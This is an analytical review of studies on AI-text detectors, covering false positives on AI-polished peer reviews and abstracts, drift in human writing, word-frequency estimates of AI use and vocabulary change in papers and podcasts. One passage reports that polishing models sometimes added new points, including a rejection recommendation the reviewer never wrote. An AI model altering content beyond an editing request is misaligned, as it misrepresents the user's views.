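Current detectors do much better when the edits only polish the text. Rounak Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, started from 3,499 reviews of computer science papers, all from 2017 or earlier. (APT-Eval's lead author is a different Saha, Shoumik.) The researchers gave the editing model only the review and told it to improve the grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the structure, meaning and technical content. They dropped any edited review more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

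In the harder part of the test, five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, polished the reviews. Pangram 3.0 labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and an early 2026 version of GPTZero labelled 3.4%. On the untouched reviews, the rates were 0% and 1%, respectively. Both detectors still caught over 95% of the reviews that a model had written from the paper alone.

Both products also offer the label "mixed", and they differ sharply in how often they apply it to the remaining polished reviews. Pangram labeled 74.7% of all polished reviews human and 22.2% mixed, while GPTZero labeled 10.5% human and 86.1% mixed. A user who acts only on the label "AI" will find little difference between the two detectors, but one who also acts on "mixed" will get about 25 flags per hundred polished reviews from Pangram and 90 from GPTZero.

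Pangram's rate fell from 42.56% in APT-Eval to 3.1% here, but the texts, the editing models and the labels all changed along with the detector, so the fall doesn't show how much Pangram has improved. The editing model alone makes a tenfold difference. Pangram classified 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, compared with 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% for Qwen 3 30B. GPTZero classified 9.2% of the reviews polished by Qwen as AI.

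Saha and colleagues saw the same dependence in a classifier they trained themselves, which treated polished reviews as a separate class. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of polished reviews when trained on text from all five models. When they left Qwen's text out of the training data, it wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews Qwen had polished.

They also tried other kinds of help:

- They accepted every suggestion that Grammarly, a grammar checker, made on 100 reviews. Pangram called 89 of the results human, 11 mixed and none AI.
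- They translated reviews from English into German, Chinese or Japanese and back with two different services, to imitate a reviewer who writes in another language. Pangram's "AI" rate ranged from about 1% to at least 4.5%.
- They added style instructions such as "use short sentences" to the polishing prompt, and the rate was 2.42%.

Saha and colleagues conclude that Grammarly-style edits pose no risk of a false "AI" label from Pangram, but their sample is too small to show that. A detector with a true error rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 100 reviews, so the result for Grammarly barely differs, statistically, from the result for polishing. The test that translates reviews into another language and back may overstate the error rate, because it uses machine translation twice, while a reviewer who writes in Chinese needs only one translation.

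Models asked to polish a review often added new points when they were given the paper, when they weren't told to preserve the technical content, or when the word limit exceeded the length of the draft. One reviewer had written that the results looked good but that the subject was outside their expertise. The "polished" version opened by recommending rejection and then asked for more experiments. Pangram labelled about 20% of reviews from such loose prompts "AI". Those labels are partly right, even though the reviewer may have meant only to fix the English.

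Humanisers, tools that paraphrase a text to get it past detectors, can make a flag more likely. When Saha and colleagues ran polished reviews through one, the share GPTZero labelled "AI" rose from 3.0% to 65.6%, while Pangram's rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%.

Pangram released version 4 on July 29, 2026. The company eesel, which checks its own blog with the product, reported in its *Pangram 4 review* that nobody outside Pangram had tested the new version yet. Desai and colleagues later tested version 4.1, but not on human text edited with AI.

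*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a test of Pangram version 4.1 on a published article that openly credits some passages to ChatGPT. Pangram rated the whole article 93% human and marked some of the ChatGPT passages as human with high confidence. One article isn't enough to estimate an error rate. In another trial, unchanged sentences received different labels when the text around them changed. If a sentence's label depends on the surrounding text, editing one paragraph could change the verdict on another that the writer left alone.

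### Editing and generation leave different traces

In August 2026, Shan, Lee and Hao's *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* tested whether AI-edited text is simply a weaker version of AI-generated text, which would easily explain why edited text is flagged. Three models edited each of 980 human originals with 31 prompts at three target levels of change, producing 273,420 texts. The originals covered five genres, including Wikipedia articles, paper abstracts and short stories. The study compared the edited texts with about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts that eight models had generated.

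Shan, Lee and Hao measured 14 simple features of style in every text. Two of them, lexical diversity and entropy, separated generated text from human text across nearly all the models and genres. Lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was about two standard deviations above the human average in generated texts. Entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its words over its vocabulary, was about one standard deviation above the human average.

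On average, editing raised lexical diversity only a little and lowered entropy slightly. Entropy fell when prompts asked for a shorter text and rose when they asked for more detail. One of the three editors, GPT-OSS 120B, raised entropy overall, as AI generation does.

The paper's most striking result, a very large fall in the share of content words (as opposed to words like "the" and "of"), is less reliable. The paper treats this fall as the main mark of editing, but its own breakdowns by type of edit and by genre mostly show a rise, and no combination of those figures could produce so large a fall. Its results on entropy, diversity and classifier tests are better evidence that editing differs from generation.

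In one such test, a classifier used the 14 measurements to sort texts into three classes.

| True class | Taken for human | Taken for AI-edited | Taken for AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.5% | 19.1% | 6.4% |
| AI-edited | 31.9% | 62.6% | 5.5% |
| AI-generated | 5.0% | 5.8% | 89.2% |

When the classifier mislabeled an edited text, it nearly always labeled it as human. It was no more likely to label an edited text as generated than an unedited human one. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the edited texts in this test were all variants of just 20 human originals, which Shan, Lee and Hao had set aside for building and testing the classifiers.

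### Why the flag rates differ so much

A rate of 5.5% seems hard to reconcile with 42.56% or 88%, and lighter editing can't explain the difference. Most of the edited texts in the August study had been changed far more than APT-Eval's most lightly edited texts. Only about 2% differed from their originals in 20% of the words or less, and more than half differed in 60% to 80%. The prompts included "Paraphrase this" and "Make this longer with more evidence".

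Much of the difference comes from what the detector measures. Edited texts used "notably" 27 times as often as human texts and "consequently" 21 times as often. None of the 14 style measurements would capture this, but a neural detector that processes the words themselves can. Shan, Lee and Hao ran one such detector, EditLens, which scores how heavily AI has edited a text and is the basis of Pangram 3.0. It separated edited from human texts with an AUC of 0.97, against 0.80 for the style measurements. The style measurements were better at separating edited from generated texts, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.85 for EditLens.

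The rest depends on which labels a detector can give and where its thresholds lie. The next table uses the full set of 273,420 edited texts. In the two middle columns, each detector had to label every text either human or generated. The last column uses the same EditLens scores but adds a third label, "edited", for scores between 0.16 and 0.63.

| Words changed by the model | Style measurements, two labels: called AI | EditLens, two labels: called AI | EditLens, three labels: called AI |
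|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 8.5% | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| 20–40% | 17.3% | 64.1% | 2.8% |
| 40–60% | 26.9% | 85.8% | 17.5% |
| 60–80% | 32.4% | 94.3% | 38.6% |
| Over 80% | 26.5% | 92.0% | 47.0% |

With only two labels, the threshold for calling a text AI was 0.28, because that best separated untouched human texts from generated ones. Most edited texts scored above it. Adding the third label raised the threshold for "AI" to 0.63, and the share of texts labeled AI among those with 20% to 40% of their words changed fell from 64.1% to 2.8%, even though the texts and their scores were the same.

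The style-based classifier shows the same effect. When its only options were human and generated, it labeled about 28% of all edited texts as generated, about five times the 5.5% in the three-way test.

This accounts for much of the gap between the results for APT-Eval and the peer reviews. Saha and Feizi gave every detector two labels and set the thresholds without any edited texts, so edited texts could easily fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Saha and colleagues counted only the "AI" label from products that also had a "mixed" label. The models inside the detectors also matter. A smaller version of EditLens, also with two labels, flagged 54.4% of the most lightly edited texts, while the larger one flagged 14.6%.

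Even without a middle label, strict thresholds can keep detectors from flagging much AI-polished writing, but the detectors then miss more fully generated text. In the peer-review test, Saha and colleagues set thresholds for the open detectors that flagged none of a sample of human reviews from 2013 to 2015. Binoculars then flagged 0.1% of polished reviews but caught only about 22% of fully generated ones. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 4.6% of polished reviews and caught about 70% of fully generated ones.

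### If the rules ban all AI help

Saha and Feizi count a flag on a lightly edited text as a mistake. A teacher or editor who forbids any use of AI would count it as a success, and would count an edited text that gets through as a failure. In early 2025 Pangram flagged 43% of Llama-2's lightest edits and none of the untouched originals, a respectable result for such small traces. Under a total ban, Pangram 3.0 would miss three quarters of the polished reviews, even if the organisers also acted on the label "mixed".

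So the objection is sound when the accusation is only that someone used AI. Calling a review "AI-generated" is a stronger claim, that a model produced the content, and it is false when a model only tidied the grammar. Saha and colleagues read the polished reviews that the commercial detectors had labelled "AI" and confirmed that the models had added no new technical points. Under a total ban, the organisers would be right to object to those reviews, but they would be wrong to conclude that a model had produced the content.

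Even under a ban, two people who break the rule in the same way face different risks of detection if one uses GPT-5 and the other uses Gemini. If the rule exempted ordinary grammar checkers, as many people would expect, acting on a "mixed" result would have wrongly flagged 11 of the 100 reviews edited with Grammarly.

### From edited texts to people who edit

These experiments measure how likely a detector is to flag text that a model has edited in a certain way, but not how many people edit that way. The overall false positive rate depends on both. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. At its rate of 3.1%, Pangram 3.0 would falsely flag about 2,300 of them if every reviewer polished their reviews with a model, but only about 230 if one in ten did.

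AI editing seems to be common. Saha and colleagues cite ChatGPT usage data in which nearly two thirds of writing requests concern text that the user supplied. This doesn't show what share of essays are edited with AI, though, because one essay might account for twenty requests or none.

The edits in these studies also don't closely resemble what writers do. A researcher sends each text to a model once and keeps the whole result, while a student may take three suggestions out of ten, rewrite a paragraph, ask again, and then undo half the changes. Some of what students do would leave fewer traces than the edits in the studies, and some, such as asking a model to "make this better" with the assignment attached, would leave more. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that real polishing is private and that their variants are only plausible examples of it.

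The experiments also edit texts chosen without regard to whether their writers would have wanted help. The people who use a model are probably those who find writing in English hardest. Their drafts may need heavier correction than the average review from 2017, and in the August study, texts that were changed more were generally more likely to be flagged. If so, an experiment's average flag rate would understate the risk for the people most likely to polish their work with AI.

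Every original in these studies dates from 2022 or earlier, and most are much older. This makes the comparison clean, because nobody doubts that a person wrote them. However, the unedited originals show how detectors treat people who wrote unaided years ago, but not people who write unaided today after several years of reading AI prose.

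## Backtests on human writing from later years

To test a detector on how people write today without AI help, a researcher needs recent text that was certainly written that way, and few collections qualify. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained an excess of words typical of AI. The estimate is based on changes in word frequencies since 2022, so it can't separate AI use from changes in how people write without it.

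Ren and colleagues used a backtest to work around the lack of recent human text. They pretended that AI writing had spread after 2010, so that a developer could trust text to be human only up to that year. They then tested detectors on abstracts that scientists posted to the paper repository arXiv up to 2020. Since these abstracts predate ChatGPT, almost any that a detector flags is a false positive.

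### The results from 2010 to 2020

Ren and colleagues sampled 10,000 abstracts from every second year of the decade. To make AI counterparts, they had a language model summarise an abstract, write a new one from the summary and check the grammar. They then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 2,500 human abstracts from 2010 and 2,500 AI ones from four current models. They kept this detector fixed for the rest of the experiment, and it scored each sentence separately, flagging any above 0.5. They tested it on 1,000 new human abstracts and 1,000 new AI ones for each test year, and repeated the procedure on ten random splits of the data.

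They also trained two detectors that adapt to each test year by learning from its unlabelled text. Both had labelled AI text, but only one had labelled human text, all of it from 2010. The table gives the results for human sentences, along with results from a word-frequency method that estimates the AI share of a whole collection without judging individual sentences.

| Method | Human sentences passed, 2010 | Human sentences passed, 2020 | Counted as AI, 2010 | Counted as AI, 2020 |
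|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector | 85.9% | 73.4% | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Adapted, without human labels | 90.2% | 89.8% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Adapted, with human labels from 2010 | 91.1% | 85.9% | 8.9% | 14.1% |
| Word-frequency estimate | – | – | 2.3% | 15.1% |

The fixed detector's false positive rate nearly doubled. Its scores for AI sentences stayed fairly stable over the decade, so the human sentences had changed. A false positive rate can rise by no more than the total variation distance between the two sets of human sentences, so the distance between those from 2010 and 2020 must be at least 0.125, apart from sampling error.

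The detector adapted without human labels hardly drifted, but it caught less AI text than the fixed one. Adding human labels from 2010 brought back some of the drift. By 2020, the detector with those labels wrongly flagged as many human sentences as the fixed detector had at the start.

Few people would use a detector that flags 14% of human sentences, so it is useful to estimate the rise at stricter thresholds. If the scores followed bell curves, as in the theoretical example, the fixed detector's results would correspond to a shift in human scores of about 0.45 standard deviations. The same shift would raise a 1% false positive rate to 3%, and a 0.01% rate to about 0.05%. These figures are a rough guide, because real scores may not follow a bell curve near such strict thresholds.

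### How the word-frequency method works

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) introduced the word-frequency method for peer reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted it to papers in *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers*. They have a model reduce each paragraph from before ChatGPT to an outline, then write a new paragraph from the outline. For every word in the vocabulary, they calculate the share of human sentences (p) and the share of AI sentences (q) that contain it.

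These shares give each sentence x a probability of appearing in human text, P(x). It is the product of p for every word the sentence contains and 1 − p for every word it lacks. Using q instead gives Q(x), the probability of the sentence appearing in AI text. If a share α of all sentences is AI, the probability of x is

(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection of sentences most probable. With only one word, this reduces to

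α = (r − p) / (q − p)

where r is the share of new sentences that contain the word, provided r lies between p and q.

Suppose a word used to appear in 2% of human sentences, appears in 6% of AI sentences, and now appears in 2.6% of all sentences. The estimated share of AI sentences is (2.6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 15%. The estimate would be the same if people had written every sentence and had just started using the word slightly more often. Across thousands of words, some of these changes cancel out, but a general shift in human prose towards AI vocabulary does not.

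The backtest found this kind of error, since the true AI share of the human sentences was practically zero in both years. On test sets that were half AI, the estimated AI share rose by 11.4 percentage points over the decade.

The method has done much better over shorter periods. Liang and colleagues fitted it to papers from 2020 and tested it on mixtures of AI text and human text from 2022, with known AI shares from 0% to 25%. The error was always below 3.5 percentage points. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates for November 2022, almost all of which came before ChatGPT's release, including 2.4% for computer science abstracts, 2.5% for mathematics and 3.4% for the Nature journals. At the backtest's average pace of 1.3 points a year, these estimates would have been closer to 5%.

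By September 2024, the estimates had reached 22.5% for computer science and 7.7% for mathematics. An error of two or three points makes little difference to the conclusion about computer science, but it could account for a third of the mathematics figure.

Some words are also used at a much steadier rate than others. "Realm", "intricate", "showcasing" and "pivotal" stayed rare in computer science abstracts from 2010 to 2022, then surged in 2023. Liang and colleagues' main estimates for papers use the whole vocabulary. An estimator limited to words that were this steady before 2023 might drift less.

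### Changes in who was writing

Drift was probably slower in Liang and colleagues' checks partly because they fitted a separate model to each field. Ren and colleagues describe sampling abstracts by year, without matching them by field. Computer science grew from a small part of arXiv in 2010 to one of its largest fields by 2020, so their earlier and later samples probably differ in subject as well as date.

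Estimates of this kind vary widely by field. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) grouped journal publications into 234 combinations of country and field. They took up to 2,000 publications from 2020 in each group, had a model rephrase the abstracts, and fitted a single word-frequency estimator to all of them. On publications from 2021, before AI writing was common, the average estimate was 4.4%. It was below 1% in mathematics and physics but 17% in economics and in the humanities. Computer science was also among the fields whose older writing most resembled AI text.

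The apparent AI share of arXiv could therefore have risen as computer science grew, even if no scientist changed style. That part of the drift would be covariate shift, which a developer could correct by giving more weight to computer science abstracts from 2010. The 12.5-point rise probably overstates how much individual scientists' prose changed, though the shift would still cause false positives in an uncorrected detector.

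When Wu and Yao fitted a separate baseline to each group, the average estimate stayed about the same, but the standard deviation between groups fell from 5.2 points to 1.6. Relative to the separate baselines, a single baseline overestimated AI use in the United States and Britain in 2025 and underestimated it in Russia and Japan. Because the error from drift differs between groups, it can distort comparisons between them. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) makes such comparisons, with Liang and colleagues' method as its main measure of AI content.

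### Estimates for 2023 and 2025

Ren and colleagues also trained detectors on abstracts from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The fixed detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the adapted detector did without human labels. Pangram 3.3.2, which scored whole abstracts, came close to the adapted detector's estimate.

The true rise is unknown, but Ren and colleagues think the lower estimates are closer to it because the fixed detector overcounted AI in the backtest and the adapted one didn't drift. They suggest that a large, professionally trained detector like Pangram can withstand drift in human writing, at least so far.

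That is plausible, but the agreement between Pangram and the adapted detector is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may undercount AI text for different reasons. The adapted detector misses more AI text than the fixed one. Pangram's version 3.0 labeled about three quarters of AI-polished peer reviews as human, and version 3.3.2 may similarly label many polished abstracts as human. Some of the threefold gap could therefore come from AI-assisted sentences that only the fixed detectors count as AI.

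### How well the decade stands in for today

The backtest covers one genre and mostly small models, and detectors differ widely even on the same human text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers from 2018 to 2022. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of the unedited manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2%, a detector based on RoBERTa 93.1%, and one simple test of word predictability 100%.

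Park and colleagues also scored the manuscripts after professional human editors had revised them. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose to 31.6%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. (The paper's tables give different sizes for these changes but the same directions.) The same change in human style can therefore raise one detector's false positive rate and lower another's. The doubling that Ren and colleagues found is good evidence that drift can cause serious errors, but it can't be used as a correction factor for Pangram or GPTZero.

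Testing single sentences may understate the problem for longer texts. Averaging over several sentences removes much of the random variation in scores, but not any shift the sentences share. In the bell-curve model, averaging four independent sentences turns a shift of 0.45 standard deviations into one of 0.9, which would raise a 1% false positive rate to nearly 8% instead of 3%. Sentences in a real document aren't independent, so the true effect would be smaller. Longer texts also give the detector more evidence, which is why commercial products require them.

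The ten-year gap probably overstates the problem for current detectors, many of which use human text from as late as 2021. The human abstracts in the training data dated from 2010, but the AI versions came from models that had learned from much more recent prose. A detector trained on both may partly learn to separate older phrasing from newer, and then flag abstracts from 2020 for sounding modern. Current detectors' training data has the same mismatch in age, though over fewer years.

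However, none of the writers in the backtest had read or used AI prose, and scientific writing has changed faster since people began to do so. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and found that the arrival of language models caused an abrupt rise in certain style words and affected vocabulary more than the Covid pandemic did. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) also finds faster change in abstracts on arXiv and the medical repository medRxiv.

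Both studies measure all abstracts together, including those that AI wrote or edited, so neither shows how much unaided writing has changed. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* warns that the features it tracks may reflect light editing, translation or ordinary changes in language. The direction of change probably matters as much as the speed. Scientists in 2015 had no AI style to imitate, but people who now pick up phrases from AI text, or accept a model's edits, make their writing more like the text that detectors are built to flag. The same amount of change could therefore produce more false positives than it did between 2010 and 2020.

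### Drift in AI text

AI writing also changes with each new model, but developers can respond to that much more easily. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 human abstracts. Pangram 3.2 judged only 34% of the rewrites AI-generated or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on text from older models and flagged none of the human abstracts.

Pangram got far better results in its own test. A day after GPT-5.4's release, Masrour's *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (2026) reported that the detector had labelled 1,135 of 1,141 GPT-5.4 samples fully AI-generated, though it had not been trained on that model's output. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The type of text and the prompt are more likely causes, since Masrour's samples covered many uses and prompts, while Ren and colleagues tested only short scientific abstracts.

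When Pangram (2026) announced version 3.3 in May, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had passed as human. Ren and colleagues then found that version 3.3.2 was much better at detecting the GPT-5.4 abstracts, presumably because Pangram had added that model's output to its training data.

Pangram produced its 1,141 samples within about a day of GPT-5.4's release, far faster than anyone could collect as many verified human texts from 2026. Pangram's gap in coverage of GPT-5.4 mainly caused it to miss AI text, whereas changes in how people write lead to false accusations.

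## Observations of writing and disputed flags since 2022

For most text published since the release of ChatGPT, only the writer knows how much AI contributed, so researchers who observe a change in the text have to infer its cause. A word may become more common because people paste in a model's sentences, or because people who read a lot of AI prose have started to write like it. Both make ordinary work less like writing from before ChatGPT, but the second puts people at risk of a false flag even if they never use AI.

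### Words that rose and fell in scientific papers

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate", "realm", "pivotal" and "showcasing" surged in 2023 but began to fall around April 2024, just after researchers publicly linked such words to ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Geng and Trotta suggest these two words are too common to make a reader suspicious.

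A less noticeable change is that words ChatGPT avoids, such as "is" and "are", have slowly become rarer in abstracts. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found in *Beyond Via* that "the" and "of" also became rarer up to early 2026. When they had a range of models revise 2,000 abstracts from 2022, most of the models used these two words less often than the original abstracts did. A writer may delete "delve" from a model's draft but is unlikely to put back a missing "the", so the frequency of common words is probably a steadier sign of AI use across a large collection, though it reveals almost nothing about a single abstract.

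*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) shows similar patterns in journals from the publisher MDPI. The table gives the share of abstracts that contain each word, based on more than 237,000 abstracts from 2021 and 264,000 from 2025.

| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enhance | 3.1% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| robust | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
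| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| crucial | 3.3% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| thus | 4.8% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

Researchers disagree about why "delve" became less common. Geng and Trotta think that authors kept using models but began to edit out words that revealed this. They argue that a new model can't have started the decline, because it began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But Geng and colleagues later found that newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Both explanations may be right, since authors' edits could have caused the first drop and newer models could have kept the words rare. Newer models also favour different words. "Via" and "beyond" did not become clearly more common in paper titles than their earlier trends predicted until 2025.

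None of these counts can separate imitation of AI writing from use of AI. Geng and colleagues come closest to allowing for drift. They fit a straight line to each word's frequency from 2015 to 2021, extend it to the present, and attribute any departure from it to AI. The lines predicted the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well. They can account for a slow change already under way, but if people's own writing changed abruptly after 2022, the method would count that as AI use. The MDPI study makes a stronger assumption. It estimates a 74% chance that AI influence explains an "enhance" in a 2025 abstract, which in effect attributes the word's whole rise since 2021 to AI.

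The affected vocabulary is fairly small. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tracked 14,484 common words through the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words surged, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined, including plain words such as "good", "show" and "happen". These words make up 7% of the common vocabulary tested, which could be a substantial change for a detector that weighs many words at once. Bekkerman and colleagues call the number negligible compared with the tens of millions of distinct strings in their collection, but most of those strings must be extremely rare.

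Geng and Trotta ran the detector Binoculars on the first 1,000 arXiv abstracts of each year from 2018 to 2025 and found no change in the average score. But Binoculars seems unable to detect AI help in abstracts, since its scores also barely changed when GPT-4o mini had revised the same texts.

### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Researchers can study whether people imitate AI wording by looking at unscripted conversation, where speakers can't paste in a model's words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, covering 1,326 episodes and 22 million words. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common. The overall rise was moderate but statistically significant, while a set of synonyms showed no clear trend.

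That result is suggestive at best. One of the five words that individually rose significantly is "align", which people also use when discussing AI alignment, a popular subject on such podcasts. The mix of speakers also changed, with Lex Fridman's podcast supplying about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. "Crucial" and "realm", both well-known chatbot words, became significantly rarer.

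*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) has a much stronger design, and a revised version extends to April 2026. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from the audio and kept 824,634 podcast episodes. To estimate how common a word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that their combined frequency tracked that word's frequency before ChatGPT's release.

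Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The excess was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while in sports podcasts the word was slightly less common than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release.

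Use of "delve" then fell in speech as well. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. This suggests that some people now avoid the word, since its use should have only returned to the old level if speakers had merely stopped seeing it in AI text. However, newer GPT models also use "delve" less than people do, and speakers may be imitating them.

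Yakura and colleagues also tested imitation directly in an experiment with 496 people. A chatbot described pictures using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% of them noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. This shows that people can adopt a chatbot's words without knowing it. However, the experiment measured the effect only minutes later and only for single words, whereas detectors respond to whole patterns of style.

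Imitation is therefore real, but so far it looks much smaller than the change in writing. In Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or one extra use in roughly 700,000 words. "Underscore" became more than 30 times as common in MDPI abstracts between 2021 and 2025, yet of the 12 words whose use in speech changed most in Yakura and colleagues' study, it was the only one that fell. Most of its rise in print probably comes from people using models. Speech may still understate imitation in writing, since few people say "underscore" in conversation. A scientist who has read hundreds of AI-polished abstracts could also easily copy their style when writing one.

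Much AI use also falls between imitation and pasting. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which essays by people who relied heavily on a model formed a cluster separate from essays by people who had no access to one. People who only asked the model for advice, or used it like a search engine, wrote essays closer to the unaided ones. If this holds more widely, a detector would probably miss much of this lighter use, and the word counts would reflect only part of it.

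### What SnapJudge finds on arXiv

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues published a survey of arXiv as part of their work on SnapJudge. For each month from 2018 to 2026, they sampled papers containing proofs and took one random proof and one random prose passage from each. They scored these with a version of their detector that reads LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset papers, at a threshold set for a 0.01% false positive rate. It flagged 0.008% of proofs and 0.003% of prose passages from 2018, 2019 and 2021.

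The flagged share of mathematics stayed near zero until 2023. By August 2026 it had reached 23.1% for prose and 17.6% for proofs, and its growth was accelerating. Drift in unaided writing is very unlikely to explain this rise. In the bell-curve model, human scores would have to shift by about three standard deviations to raise the false positive rate from 0.01% to 23.1%. In the backtest by Ren and colleagues, a decade of change amounted to about 0.45 standard deviations.

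Bekkerman and colleagues, by contrast, found practically no effect of AI on the vocabulary of mathematics papers. This may be partly because their data end in 2025 and AI came late to mathematics. Their method also counts words and leaves out formulas. Huang and colleagues found that the way an AI model writes formulas helps identify its text. Their detector caught far fewer AI passages when they removed the mathematics.

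It is harder to say how many of the flagged passages are AI-generated and how many are AI-assisted. The detector behind the survey has only two labels, and Huang and colleagues found that their two-label detectors can't reliably tell polished text from generated text. Even at a threshold set for a 0.005% false positive rate, these detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of the human peer reviews that Saha and colleagues had polished with AI. If the arXiv detector flagged 42% of polished mathematics passages, and authors had polished 55% of all passages, polishing alone could account for the whole 23.1%.

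To separate the two, Huang and colleagues trained new detectors with a third label. They made the examples for it by having a model rewrite human passages once, asking it to improve fluency and clarity without changing the meaning. The table shows how the three-label version of SnapJudge, which reads images of pages, classified the harder set of peer reviews.

| Reviews | Judged human | Judged polished | Judged generated |
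|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited human reviews (468) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Human reviews polished by AI (1,887) | 55.4% | 44.3% | 0.4% |
| Reviews written by AI (3,350) | 0.4% | 3.0% | 96.5% |

Almost no polished review received the label "generated", which is an excellent result for someone who is allowed to polish. On real papers, though, Huang and colleagues found that the middle label, "polished", was rare. They ran three-label detectors on more than 800,000 passages of LaTeX and 360,000 of extracted text from arXiv. The detectors labelled at most 1.1% of passages "polished" in any month, compared with up to 31.1% "generated". The flagged passages from 2025 and 2026 mostly leaned strongly towards "generated", whereas flagged texts from every artificially polished collection leaned towards "polished".

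Huang and colleagues infer that people now commonly use models for more than polishing. They acknowledge that their artificial examples differ from real use, so their public demonstration groups polished text with human text and labels text as AI only if it is classified as generated.

That is a sensible choice for a tool that may lead to accusations, but the 1.1% shouldn't be taken as the share of scientific writing that AI has polished. In the table, more than half of polished reviews pass as human, and much polished mathematics may too. The detectors were also trained on examples of polishing that all came from a single instruction, applied once. A passage that an author has translated, sent through a model several times and partly rewritten may resemble the generated examples more closely, even if every idea in it is the author's.

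Huang and colleagues also mixed human and AI writing in their own paper. They drafted most of the main text themselves, had Claude polish it, then revised it again. They wrote some passages in Chinese and had Claude translate them, and Claude generated most of the first draft of the appendix. Neither "generated" nor "polished" accurately describes the whole paper.

### Commercial detectors on known human writing

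Measuring how often a detector wrongly flags human writing today requires passages known to be human, which a survey of unlabelled papers can't provide. Epoch AI tested detectors on 495 such passages. Pangram and GPTZero classified none of them as AI or "mixed". Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, with an error rate of about 10% on fiction but only 1% on blogs and scientific writing.

The clean results are somewhat weaker than they look. Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors, so the passages are not fully independent. If a detector's errors cluster on particular writers, the number of authors matters more than the number of passages, and 99 authors are too few to rule out a 2% error rate. The authors were also well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and the risk of error may be quite different for a student writing in a second language.

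Because every passage dates from before 2022, the test can't detect baseline drift. But Originality.ai's results show that drift isn't needed to explain every false flag, so a novelist the detector flags in 2026 may be writing just as novelists did in 2019.

### Two disputed flags

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that a prospective client told Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, that several detectors had flagged her writing sample as AI-generated. McGraw told the client she had written all of it herself, but didn't press the matter because the job was minor. The client, who hired someone else, confirmed to NPR that she had screened the sample but said she had based her decision on experience and fit. McGraw was paid for the sample and believes she lost the larger job because of the flags.

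The public record doesn't show whether the detectors were wrong or whether their results affected the decision. The agreement among several detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because detectors trained on human writing from the same period can make the same mistake about a newer style.

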